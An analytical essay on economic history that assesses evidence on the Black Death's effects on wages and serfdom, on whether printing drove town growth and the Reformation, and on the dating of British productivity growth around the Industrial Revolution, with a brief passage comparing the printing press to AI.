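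Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, as well as in Ireland and parts of Iberia. Farming kept expanding in Poland, where tax payments to the pope provide a check on the pollen evidence. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that the plague cannot have killed half the population everywhere.

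However, pollen shows how much land was farmed, and nobody can yet convert that into numbers of people. A crowded district might lose many people and still keep its land in use if survivors took over the empty farms. Izdebski and colleagues reply that even in England, with its adaptable rural economy, the cultivated area shrank after the plague. Their samples are 58 years apart on average, so later outbreaks, such as the one around 1360, may have caused some of the decline. They also have too little data for the Low Countries and for central and northern England, which matter most to the argument that the plague led to later growth in north-western Europe.

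### From fewer workers to higher wages

When workers die and the land remains, each survivor has more land to work and can produce more. To estimate the gain, Jedwab and colleagues use a formula from the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde:

y₁/y₀ = [(1 − φ) + φ·(L₀/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is income per head and L is population, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the plague. φ is the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources, and σ measures how easily labour can replace land in production. If 40 percent of people die, L₀/L₁ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If σ is 2, Weil and Wilde's value for poor countries today, income per head rises by 18 percent when φ is 30 percent and by 48 percent when φ is 75 percent. If σ is 0.6, Wilde's estimate for England before industrialisation, income per head rises by 48 percent when φ is 80 percent.

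Wages can rise by much more or less than income. If pay equals what one extra worker adds to output, the ratio of new to old wages is the income ratio raised to the power 1/σ. The same 48 percent gain in income then raises wages by 22 percent when σ is 2 and by 93 percent when σ is 0.6. The harder it is for labour and land to replace each other, the more of the gain goes to labourers at the expense of landowners.

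In England, real wages, which are adjusted for prices, at first fell by about 20 percent in two years for skilled and unskilled workers alike, the opposite of what this model predicts. Harvests rotted, building stopped, and consumer prices rose by 27 percent between 1348 and 1350, while Parliament and the crown capped money wages. The cap held wages down through the 1350s and then became ineffective. Real wages rose sharply by 1400 and kept rising until the middle of the 15th century, then fell as the population recovered.

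Annual earnings rose less than these daily wages. One estimate in the survey is that English peasants worked 264 days a year before the plague and 200 to 210 after it. If so, the daily wage had to rise by 26 to 32 percent to keep annual earnings level. Workers may have taken the extra days off because they could now afford to, but the historian John Hatcher argues that steady work was hard to find.

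Other places had the same disease and different results, as the survey's figures show.

| Place | Real wages by 1350 | Later course | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | down about 20% | wages up until the mid-15th century | legal cap on wages, effective in the 1350s |
| Florence | up 87% (unskilled), 27% (skilled) | wages up across northern Italy until the 16th century | city let urban wages rise but not rural ones |
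| Spain | down 9% | income per head down | already short of people for its land |
| Cairo | no figure | wages down into the 15th century | farming depended on irrigation |

Egypt provides the clearest contrast. English farmers relied on rain, so they could give up their worst land and produce more per worker on the rest. Egyptian farming depended on canals and dikes that took a fixed amount of labour to maintain. With too few people to maintain them, they decayed, floods damaged the fields and yields fell, so each remaining worker produced less.

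In England, many landowners switched from grain to sheep, which needed fewer workers, and more than 1,300 villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Jedwab and colleagues report that deserted villages were more common in counties where fewer people had died. Wages rose most where deaths were highest, so people left the less affected counties for better-paid work. Labourers often found it cheaper to break their contracts and pay the fine than to stay. Towns also competed for workers. Orvieto in Italy offered newcomers immediate citizenship and ten years free of taxes and military service.

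### Why serfdom declined in the west and hardened in the east

In 1300, serfdom was common across much of western Europe. A serf owed his lord labour or payments and could not freely leave the land. By 1500 serfdom was declining sharply in the west, but after 1500 lords in eastern Europe imposed it for the first time or made it stricter. Many scholars attribute the western decline to the plague, though Jedwab and colleagues find it unclear how the plague caused it.

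Scarce labour gives lords an incentive to outbid each other for workers, but also an incentive to agree not to. Suppose a serf produces 10 units of grain a year and keeps 4, which leaves 6 for the lord. A neighbour can offer the serf 7 and still make 3, so any one lord gains by attracting another's workers. But if all the lords agree to send runaways back, serfs still keep only 4. The outcome depends on whether the lords can enforce such an agreement and whether the peasants can resist it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom is most profitable when labour is scarce, because in a crowded country competition for land keeps wages low without force. But serfdom was widespread in the crowded Europe of 1300, so neither scarce nor abundant labour is enough to determine whether peasants are free.

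Robert Brenner, an American Marxist historian, built his famous 1976 essay *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* on this difference. He mainly attacked the work of M. M. Postan, who had explained medieval rents, wages and serfdom largely by the balance between people and land. Brenner objected that population had fallen before peasants became free in the west and before they became serfs in the east, so the fall could not by itself explain either outcome. He attributed the difference to the relative power of lords and peasants. Villages in western Germany had long managed their fields in common and had won fixed dues and some self-government. Villages further east were newer and had been settled under the direction of lords, and the people living there had less practice in acting together.

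Brenner also compared England with France, where serfdom declined as well. French peasants gained a firm hold on their land, partly because the king protected them as a source of tax revenue. English lords kept control of much more of the land and leased it in large farms to tenants who had to compete for leases. Brenner thought this competition drove improvements in English farming and, eventually, economic growth.

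The replies appeared from 1978 in the journal *Past & Present*. Postan and Hatcher answered that they had never treated population as the only cause. Guy Bois, himself a Marxist, complained that Brenner had separated class struggle from the economy it took place in. Patricia Croot and David Parker argued that small English farmers had more security than Brenner allowed and had made many of the improvements themselves. Heide Wunder argued that villages in eastern Germany also had strong communal institutions. Her objection is the most serious, because without an independent difference in peasant organisation, Brenner can only infer the peasants' weakness from the fact that they lost.

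The pollen evidence, which neither side could have known about in the 1970s, complicates the comparison of eastern and western Europe. If Polish farming kept growing through the plague, the two regions did not suffer the same shock, and comparing them cannot isolate the effect of class power. The timing also weakens the comparison, since the new eastern serfdom came a century and a half after the plague. Brenner's comparison of England and France holds up better, because parts of both countries suffered heavy losses. The comparison of England and Egypt also holds up better. In these cases the plague started a change whose direction depended on land rights, how farming was organised and the power of the state.

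The persecution of Jews shows that institutions could affect the plague's consequences within months rather than centuries. Christians in many towns blamed Jews for the plague and, Jedwab and colleagues report, killed or expelled about half of Europe's Jewish communities. Within the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, the violence scored 20 to 25 percent higher on a scale of severity in cities that were self-governing or ruled by bishops than elsewhere. The emperor and the great secular princes apparently had more reason and more power to protect the Jewish communities in their lands.

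### The plague and the growth of north-western Europe

Some economists go further and argue that the plague put England and the Low Countries on the path to later growth. Before 1348, northern Italy was the richest part of Europe. The Netherlands and England began to catch up after 1500 and eventually overtook it.

Many of the plague's effects wore off. VoxEU reports that a 10 percentage point higher death rate was associated with a fall of 8.7 points in a city's population between 1300 and 1400, but that the effect was close to zero a century or two later. The richest tenth of people owned 65 to 70 percent of wealth in the early 14th century and about 50 percent by 1450, according to data from a few parts of Italy and neighbouring Savoy, but inequality rose again in the 16th century. The fall in interest rates was once a standard example of a break at the time of the plague, but in one long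 series it looks like part of an older decline. Collins would expect the effects to fade, although these lasted much longer than his 30 to 50 years.

A lasting effect on growth would therefore need a mechanism that kept working after the population recovered. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth have proposed two. In the first, richer survivors bought more goods made in towns, so more people moved there. Towns were unhealthy, and the extra deaths slowed the population's recovery and kept incomes high. In the second, sheep and cattle farming offered women more paid work than ploughing did, so they married later and had fewer children, especially in the north-west, where the land suited pasture.

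Late marriage is weak support for the larger claim. There is evidence that poorer people in England were already marrying late a century before the plague, and late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe whose economies stagnated. The evidence on towns supports the claim better. Across 15 countries, Jedwab and colleagues associate a death rate of 40 percent with an increase of 6 to 10 percentage points in the urban share of the population by 1750. But Europe's urban share rose by only about 5 points between 1300 and 1750, so either other forces worked against the plague's effect or the correlation overstates it.

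Northern Italy is the hardest case for the theory. The plague killed about as large a share of people there as in England, and wages and income per head rose afterwards. Both began to fall when the population recovered in the 16th century, and kept falling until the 19th. In England they also fell for a time, but began a lasting rise in the 17th century as trade expanded. This was some 250 years after the plague and well before the Industrial Revolution.

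## The printing press and the Reformation

The Protestant Reformation, which divided western Christianity in the 16th century, is usually associated with two dates. Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, began printing with metal type. On 31 October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg, issued ninety-five theses against indulgences, with which the Church remitted punishment for sins in return for money. The effects of printing are harder to isolate than those of the plague, which struck towns more or less at random. Printers chose where to settle, and they preferred large, literate towns that might have accepted Luther's ideas even without a press.

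### What Gutenberg combined

Before printing, copying a Bible took one man a year, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). To make metal type for printing, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on a hard metal punch and struck it into softer metal, leaving a hollow in the shape of the letter. He fitted this into a hand mould and poured in a molten alloy of lead, tin and antimony, once for each copy of the letter he needed. The alloy had to be hard, free of pores and able to keep its shape as it cooled. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, describes the exact mixture as a trade secret. Gutenberg used oil-based ink because water-based ink does not cling well to metal, and he adapted his press from those used in winemaking.

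Gutenberg may not have finished his invention by 1450. Dittmar reports that a computer analysis of a papal document Gutenberg printed in 1456 found hundreds of different versions of each letter. Letters from one mould should match, so Gutenberg was perhaps still casting a few at a time, and other printers may have helped to develop mass production. Rivals in Avignon and Haarlem were also trying to print in those years, so Europe would probably have had printing before long without him.

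Early printers all relied on paper, backers and buyers that already existed. Paper mills were working in Islamic Spain and Sicily in the tenth century and spread to German towns such as Nuremberg between 1390 and 1450. A full set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in 4 to 10 years, and a printer paid for his paper long before he sold the books, so he usually needed a backer. Gutenberg's backer, Johann Fust, sued him in 1455 and took over much of the business. Buyers were mostly townspeople who read for their work, such as merchants, lawyers, officials and teachers. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) points out that the Church was another large early customer, and its orders included indulgences. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner and colleagues) goes further back and counts medieval clocks among the technologies that prepared the way for the Reformation.

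The price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for LSE, describe a steady fall of 2.4 percent a year that lasted over a century. That rate gives a fall of 70 percent over fifty years, consistent with the first figure. Printing therefore looks more like a change in trend than a one-time shift, and book output also shows faster growth more clearly than a sudden jump.

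### Type in East Asia and the Ottoman Empire

Printers in China had movable type around 1000 CE, some four centuries before Gutenberg. Korean printers were casting metal type by the 14th century, and a Buddhist text they printed with it in 1377 survives. Movable type did not lead to anything like the Reformation in either country.

One explanation is that the Chinese script required thousands of kinds of type, while a European printer could set any text with a few hundred, so carving a whole page into a wooden block was often cheaper in China. Blocks also let a publisher print a few copies at a time as orders came in. Another explanation is that woodblock printing had already made books fairly cheap in China, so movable type offered less of an improvement. A third, which fits Korea best, is that the court controlled most of the type and used it for small editions for officials and scholars.

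Korea provides a test because King Sejong introduced an alphabet there in the 1440s, so the country had both metal type and an alphabet at about the time Gutenberg was at work. Educated Koreans kept writing mainly in Chinese characters, and no large commercial book trade followed. The test is imperfect because Koreans group their letters into syllable blocks, so printers still needed many different pieces of type. But it suggests that the script was only part of the obstacle, and that it also mattered who owned the type and whom they printed for.

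Jewish printers were working in Ottoman Constantinople within about half a century of Gutenberg, but the city had no press for Turkish books in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in the 1720s. Later European writers reported that sultans had banned such printing in 1485 and 1515, though historians have not found the decrees. Some scholars argue that the sultans depended on religious authorities for their legitimacy and did not want to weaken those authorities' control over learning. Others point to scribes' interest in protecting their trade, the difficulty of casting type for a joined script, or a shortage of readers. Müteferrika printed only 17 works, but his permit excluded religious books, the largest part of the early European market, so we can't infer from his sales that demand for an unrestricted press would have been weak.

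All these places had printing technology, but how people used it depended on the market and the state. A claim that printing caused the Reformation therefore has to be about printing under European conditions.

### Eisenstein and Johns

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the strongest case for print as a cause of change in her 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. Each scribe who copied a manuscript added errors. A printer could give hundreds of readers in different cities the same text, table or map, and correct it in the next edition. Scholars could then compare many books side by side and build on a stable record. Eisenstein also thought print changed how people joined causes, since a reader could silently support a movement that had no advocate in his parish.

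Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books had no such built-in reliability. Printers pirated each other's work, changed texts and made mistakes, so a buyer in 17th-century London could not assume that a book contained what its author had written. In Johns's account, people had to create trust in books through the company that regulated the London book trade, the reputations of booksellers, and scientific bodies such as the Royal Society. He also argued that the culture of copying texts by hand lasted well over a century after presses had spread.

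A Bible from 1631 illustrates both positions. The royal printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and printing spread the error through the edition. Because the press had produced many identical copies, readers could easily identify the mistake by comparing theirs with other Bibles, and the crown fined the printers.

Johns has the stronger argument about reliability, but the Reformation depended more on the speed of printing than on its reliability. Printers in the 1520s often put a false place of printing on their title pages, which makes Wittenberg's output look larger than it was, but Luther's ideas still spread. Rubin similarly argues that even if scribal culture persisted, a press could reproduce a text far faster than scribes could.

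### Towns with and without presses

Dittmar used the populations of European towns to test whether printing contributed to economic growth. Of the 1,811 towns he compared, 205 had acquired a press by 1500. Those towns grew by 0.19 log points (about 21 percent) more than similar towns without one between 1500 and 1600. He found no significant difference in growth between the two groups over the previous century. He suggested that printed arithmetic books and merchants' manuals taught skills that drew trade and migrants.

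Nearly all of the advantage was in ports. In a smaller sample that he could follow from 1300 to 1800, inland towns with presses grew by a statistically insignificant 0.10 log points more than those without, while ports with presses grew by 1.39 more, a fourfold difference. Only 16 ports in that sample had a press, so the size of the difference is imprecisely estimated. The pattern fits the idea that commercial knowledge and cheap water transport each made the other more valuable.

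Printers may still have picked towns that were about to grow. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz, since the first printers learned the secret there and worked their way outwards. Let π be the change in a town's chance of having a press for each unit of log distance from Mainz, and ρ the change in its later growth. If distance affected growth only through printing, the effect of a press is

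β = ρ/π

Dittmar estimates π at −0.06 and ρ at −0.03. Dividing ρ by π gives about 0.5, or 0.58 with his unrounded figures. A press would then have raised a town's growth by 78 percentage points over the century. The estimate is very uncertain, since the 95 percent range around 0.58 runs from roughly 0.01 to 1.15.

The method fails if distance from Mainz affected growth in any other way. If it had a direct effect δ, the calculation returns β + δ/π instead of β. Because π is −0.06, dividing by it magnifies δ about 17 times. A direct effect of −0.01 would add 0.17 to the estimate, nearly as much as the 0.19 from the simpler comparison.

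Dittmar reports that distance from Mainz had no significant relation to growth before printing, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. His estimate for 1400 to 1500 is −0.05, which is further from zero than the −0.03 for the century after, and it is not significant because its margin of error is four times as wide. He also repeated the analysis with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant effect of printing. The estimate using Venice, then Europe's leading printing centre, is 0.08, with a margin of error half as wide as that for Mainz. Distance from Venice may well have affected growth directly, because the city was a commercial hub, but the result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as 0.58.

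Rubin applied the same method to religion. He recorded whether each town in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The table shows how many percentage points more likely towns with a press were to be Protestant than towns without one, after he controlled for population, universities, bishops and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich.

| Year | Plain comparison | Using distance from Mainz |
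|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no significant difference | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The two columns differ most for 1530, when presses should have mattered most. Rubin explains this by arguing that the Church's presence attracted printers but also held back reform, which hides the effect of the press in the plain comparison. Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2011), a study of German territories, does not support this explanation. It finds that a stronger Church presence did not make a territory more or less likely to become Protestant. When Rubin used another statistical technique, the estimated effect for 1600 was slightly, but not significantly, negative. The published version (Rubin 2014) gives the effect as "at minimum" 29 points by 1600, which is true only of the estimates that use distance.

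In an unpublished working paper, *Rethinking "Distance From"*, Zhao (2023) challenges the use of distance as a variable in such studies. Neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost any point will correlate with almost anything that varies geographically. She took Cantoni's finding that towns nearer Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places. The relation was still significant for 24 of them, and nearness to Rome or Vienna, both centres of Catholic power, also appeared to make a town more likely to turn Protestant.

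Her objection is stronger against Wittenberg than against Mainz. She argues that distance from Mainz could no longer have mattered by 1500, because more than 120 towns already had presses in 1480. But 40 of Europe's 100 largest towns still had none in 1500, and the first known manual on casting type appeared only in 1540. Distance probably limited where printers went. We can be much less sure that distance had no other connection with growth or religion, so the plain estimates of around 10 points are safer than the larger ones.

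Comparing whole countries shows the limits of printing's influence more clearly. Within modern borders, 56 Italian towns had presses by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, 39 in France and 24 in Spain. Italy and Spain stayed Catholic. England had presses in three towns, Denmark in two and Sweden in one, and all three countries became Protestant, largely because their kings chose to. Rubin's estimates leave such countries out, because a comparison between towns needs some that changed religion and some that didn't. Within Germany, Cologne rejected the Reformation despite being one of the main printing centres.

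In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold later studied how many printers a town had and found that competition predicted what printers published. When one more firm entered a town, book prices fell by 25 percent. Protestant ideas spread further in towns where several printers had been competing just before 1517, and those towns were also more likely to pass new laws on schooling and poor relief.

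Competition may itself reflect a livelier town, so Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*, which follows more than 7,000 firms, uses changes in competition that happened by chance, after owners died early. A death reduced the output of the printer's own firm, but new firms entered and competition in the town rose permanently. This is better evidence than distance from Mainz, because the timing of a death has little to do with a town's prospects. It is also evidence that some of the press's effect came from the market for printing rather than from the technology itself.

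### Luther, the princes and the Ottoman army

On 31 October 1517 Luther sent his theses to the archbishop of Mainz, whose agents were selling the indulgences. The story that he nailed them to a church door comes from later accounts. By the end of the year printers had issued his writings in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel, and by January 1518 the pope's theologians were examining the theses in Rome. Between 1517 and 1520 Luther wrote 30 publications, which sold over 300,000 copies. Zhao found that editions of Luther's pamphlets printed within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and those printed further away appeared only about a month apart on average.

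The printing press may explain the reach of Luther's movement better than its survival. Fourie writes in *What is an Incunabulum?* that the press made the Reformation possible, and many people cite the failure of earlier reformers as proof. The best known of them is Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher whom a Church council burned at Constance in 1415. But his followers, without printing but with the help of nobles and a good army, defeated several crusades and in 1436 won a settlement that let them keep their own form of worship in Bohemia. They had little success beyond the Czech lands.

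Luther's survival depended on politics. Hus had travelled to Constance under a promise of safe passage from Sigismund, the German king, but was executed there. The emperor Charles V kept a similar promise to Luther in 1521 and then declared him an outlaw, but Frederick of Saxony, Luther's prince, hid him in a castle. The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of territories and self-governing cities, so no ruler could shut every press or silence every preacher. Fifty of the 65 cities directly under the emperor accepted the Reformation, at least for a time. Cantoni suggests that adopting the Reformation was less risky for a prince once his neighbours had done so, because they could support him against the emperor.

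The emperor also needed those princes' help against the Ottomans. In the summer of 1526, while an Ottoman army was marching on Hungary, an imperial assembly at Speyer left religion largely to each ruler's conscience. An Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1529, and in 1532 Charles granted the Protestants a truce in return for help against the Ottomans. Rubin accepts this as a complementary explanation. It helps explain the timing of the Reformation, but explains little about why one German town converted and the next did not.

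Other reformers were already active, which makes it unlikely that the Reformation depended entirely on Luther. Huldrych Zwingli led a separate movement in Zürich and disagreed with him on doctrine, and seven of the ten leading reformers who signed a joint statement at Marburg in 1529 were not based in Wittenberg. Henry VIII, who had earlier written against Luther, took England out of the Roman Church in the 1530s because he wanted to end his marriage. However, Luther wrote 904 of the roughly 5,000 editions in a large sample of early 16th-century pamphlets, or nearly one in five, and Zwingli knew his work. Without Luther, some rulers and cities would probably still have broken with Rome within a few decades, but the date, the doctrine and the number who left together depended much more on him.

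### The press as an analogy for AI

At a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the technology would be like the printing press, which he credited with spreading knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. Printing did not always bring liberty. In Korea, movable type served the court, and European printers helped to spread religious conflict that led to long wars. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30 percent of their population.

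In other accounts, print sped up changes that were already under way. "The technology is an accelerant," historian Margaret O'Mara says of digital media in Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019). That view of print fits the evidence on Luther fairly well, since resentment of the papacy and the independence of the German cities predated his pamphlets. Dittmar and Seabold instead draw a lesson about competition, and note that a few firms now control much advanced technology. Their result may not transfer directly to AI, because books were expensive to move, which kept competition local, whereas one AI company can serve the whole world.

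Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, objects to treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the single Gutenberg moment of our age. He counts 19 new "presses", including gene editing, robotics and quantum computing, though he admits the count is unscientific. He argues that each speeds up the others. This idea of complementary technologies fits Gutenberg, who combined several techniques into one system.

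Sidley also thinks that the original press gave institutions time to adapt, because it took decades to spread across Europe. The machines did spread that slowly, but by 1517 they were in place across much of the continent, and a new text could cross it in weeks. When Charles V banned Luther's writings in 1521, hundreds of thousands of copies were already in circulation.

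## The Industrial Revolution in Britain

In the middle of the 18th century, most British manufacturing still took place in cottages and small workshops, powered by people, animals, wind and falling water. A hundred years later, Britain had steam-driven cotton mills, large ironworks and a railway network, and coal supplied about nine-tenths of the energy consumed in England and Wales. Historians usually date this change, the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840. Economists have much better data on it than on the early printing press, including estimates of output, wages and population, some of which go back to the 13th century. The debate over whether it was a single event or a process has therefore largely become a debate about growth rates.

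If the Industrial Revolution has a starting date, the best candidate is 1769, when James Watt patented an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine that spun cotton thread using rollers.

### From take-off to slow growth

In the older view, the economy changed pace within a generation. T. S. Ashton's *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830* (1948) describes a burst of invention after decades in which methods had hardly changed. W. W. Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) went further, dating Britain's "take-off" to between 1783 and 1802, when investment supposedly roughly doubled as a share of national income and growth became self-sustaining. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole then produced national accounts for the period. According to *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990), these accounts show that by the early 19th century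 national output was growing by about 3 percent a year and industrial output by about 4 percent. Deane and Cole stressed that the rise had been long and halting.

Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), calculated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates had indicated, and that industrial output in the mid-18th century had been nearly twice as high. The second finding follows from the first because estimates of the size of the economy around 1850 have barely changed since Deane and Cole, according to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, a lecture by the historian E. A. Wrigley. Slower growth to the same level must have started from a higher one. For example, growth of 3 percent a year for seventy years multiplies output by 7.9, while growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 4. If output ends at the same level in both cases, it must have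 started about twice as high in the slower one.

The economist Nicholas Crafts reached similar results independently. Wrigley quotes Crafts's estimates for national product per head, which grew by 0.31 percent a year in 1700–60 and 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. At the second rate, income per head would take about 200 years to double.

These revisions moved much of the growth to an earlier period. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, cites estimates that income per head rose by about 60 percent between 1650 and 1750. Around 1600, two-thirds of English men worked in farming and a fifth in manufacturing, but by the mid-18th century the shares were about 40 percent each. Farming had become far more productive, since the population grew by some 40 percent between 1600 and 1750 while the number of men working in farming fell by a tenth. Hardy (2016), in *The making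 of Industrial Britain*, reports that by about 1710 manufacturing and building already employed 37.7 percent of working men and women, though some of them also did farm work.

Rondo Cameron made the most extreme form of the argument in *The Industrial Revolution: A Misnomer* (1982), which held that the term misrepresented economic change that had been slow and uneven and had no clear beginning. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, accepts the lower figures but not Cameron's conclusion. In a Malthusian economy, better methods feed more people, who then have less land each, so incomes fall back. British output in these decades kept ahead of a fast-growing population for long enough to break that pattern. Komlos thinks "revolution" fits such a change on a scale of centuries. He is right about that, but "revolution" then describes only the size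 of the change, as it did for Childe.

### How fast industries fit into a slow economy

Nobody disputes that cotton changed at great speed, and slow national growth is compatible with that. Suppose a modern sector makes up a share s of the economy and grows at a rate g₁, while the rest grows at g₂. National growth is the weighted average

g = s·g₁ + (1 − s)·g₂

If the modern sector has 5 percent of output and grows by 8 percent a year while the rest of the economy grows by 1 percent, national growth is 0.4 + 0.95, or 1.35 percent. On its own, that national figure would look fairly ordinary. After thirty years, the modern sector produces ten times as much as before and has 28 percent of output, and national growth has more than doubled to 3 percent. Each sector grew at a constant rate throughout, so no date in those thirty years marks an acceleration.

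The example leaves out price changes, which were large for cotton. Harley reports that the relative price of a standard piece of printing calico fell by about four-fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. If the modern sector's price falls by that much in the example, total output rises over the thirty years by 78 percent at the old prices but only 44 percent at the new ones, because cloth then has less weight in the total. Both figures are valid, and Crafts acknowledged that his own estimates involve a problem of this kind.

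Cheaper cotton also raised British incomes less than the industry's output would suggest, because foreigners bought so much of it. Between 1800 and 1850 the prices of British exports fell by nearly half relative to the prices of imports, so foreign customers got much of the benefit. According to Harley, an exporting country can in theory become poorer after a great improvement in its main industry, though he thinks real income in Britain rose somewhat.

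The economist Peter Temin objected in 1997 that the improvement cannot have been confined to cotton and iron. If other industries had not improved, Britain should have exported cotton cloth and imported its pottery, soap and hardware, but it exported those as well. Crafts and Harley replied with a model of trade in which a crowded country short of farmland exports all sorts of manufactures to pay for food, even if most of its industries use old methods. Their model makes Temin's evidence inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the other industries failed to improve.

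### The case for keeping the word

Berg and Hudson begin their defence of the Industrial Revolution by questioning the quality of Crafts's numbers. Crafts weighted industries using tables of occupations drawn largely from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children. Peter Lindert, who helped to compile the tables, warned that the figures for large groups could be off by as much as 60 percent and called some of the figures for smaller groups "little more than guesses". Crafts's sample of industries also left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering. He had so little evidence on services that he assumed their productivity grew no faster than that of industry.

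Errors of this size make any estimate unreliable, including a high one. Berg and Hudson give a reason to expect the growth estimates to be too low, since small firms in new trades left the fewest records and may have improved the most. But later work has continued to support slower growth, and Harley describes it as the consensus.

Berg and Hudson's other, better argument is that growth rates may be the wrong way to detect this kind of change, even if economists measure them perfectly. Papermaking and wool grew slowly while they were mechanising, and coal mining and building grew respectably with hand tools. Berg and Hudson look instead at new techniques and ways of organising work, the employment of women and children, the specialisation of whole regions, and population growth. Stephenson makes a similar case in *What was the Industrial Revolution?*, a collection of short statements by historians.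 At the start of the 18th century most masters avoided employing people directly, but by the early 19th they wanted large numbers of workers under factory supervision and at regular hours. In the same collection, Hudson now calls the change gradual but cumulative, and gives figures in which industry's share of national output fell from 41 percent in 1700 to 33 percent in 1801.

The size of the area measured matters as much as the quantity measured. Komlos quotes the historian François Crouzet, who thought the revolution happened in a few small districts, such as south Lancashire and the area around Birmingham. A farmer in East Anglia might have noticed little except cheaper shirts, while a weaver in Lancashire could see his trade change within his working life.

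Contemporary comments changed with the available evidence. Hardy finds no sign of a take-off in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), which describes commerce and manufactures advancing continually since the reign of Elizabeth I. Thirty years later the writer Patrick Colquhoun could not contemplate the progress of manufactures "without wonder and astonishment". In 1820 the mill owner Robert Owen thought the country's productive power had increased enormously over the previous half-century but that working people had become worse off. Smith published seven years after the two patents and had known Watt in Glasgow. If an observer as well informed as Smith missed the turning point, or saw that there was not yet much to notice, the patents were poor signals on their own.

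### When English productivity began to grow

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) try to date the start of productivity growth, meaning a rise in what the country could produce from the same land, labour and equipment. Wages alone are a poor guide, since they rose after the Black Death because workers were scarce, while methods stayed the same.

In the simplest version of their model, wages depend on productivity and on the number of people sharing the land:

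w = φ + a − α·l

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how steeply wages fall as the population grows. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α by treating the Black Death as an experiment. They compare the change in wages with the change in population between the 1340s and the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because wages were legally capped, and get 0.70. If the population halves and nothing else changes, wages should rise by 62 percent. If they rise by 80 percent instead, productivity must have risen by about 11 percent.

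The wage data are the pay of unskilled building workers, and the population data combine manorial records with later parish registers. Both are averages for each decade from 1250 to 1860. By the 1630s, once the population had recovered from the plague, wages and population were both almost exactly what they had been in 1300, so the model implies no productivity growth in between. Later in the 17th century, wages and population began to rise together, which is possible in this model only if productivity rises.

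Their statistical model allows one break in the growth rate at any date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600, with a 60 percent probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it came before 1680. The table shows average productivity growth in three versions of the model.

| Version of the model (percent per decade) | Before 1600 | From 1600 | From 1810 |
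|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. As Britain turned to coal, it depended less on woods for fuel and on fields to feed draught animals, so population growth lowered wages less than before. Their estimate of land's weight in production falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. With this decline included, their model can explain 19th-century wages with much less productivity growth. The years after 1810 therefore look more dramatic if the reduced dependence on land is counted as higher productivity than if it is treated separately.

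The date of 1600 is less certain than the paper's title might suggest, since there is a 27 percent chance that the break came after 1680. The model also assumes that growth changes in steps, as in the trend-break equation in the first section, so it would give a date even for a gradual acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues chose the date of the second break, 1810, themselves. Their estimates have also changed, as their March 2023 draft put growth at 3 percent per decade from 1600 and 6 percent from 1770. Their measure of productivity covers whatever the model can't otherwise explain, including better laws, foreign trade and the exploitation of colonies.

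Other estimates differ. In an earlier series that the economic historian Gregory Clark built from wages, rents and returns on capital, English productivity is no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the difference between his results and theirs to a calculation error in one edition of the series and to the way Clark weighted his data. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, use output rather than wages. They find no trend growth in income per head before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. This start of growth is some sixty years later than 1600 but still a century before 1769.

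So the famous inventions cannot have started English growth. The cause has to lie near 1600, and Bouscasse and colleagues list several candidates from around that time, including the sale of monastic land after the Reformation, the spread of printing and literacy, the arrival of skilled refugees from the Continent, and the growth of London from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament a firm hold over the crown, probably came too late to have started English growth, although some economists have treated it as the foundation.

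The inventions may still explain why growth continued. Song China, ancient Rome and the Dutch Republic all had long periods of rising income that ended, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone calls efflorescences. England's growth from 1600 might have been another, and an economist with perfect figures up to 1760 could not have told whether it would last.
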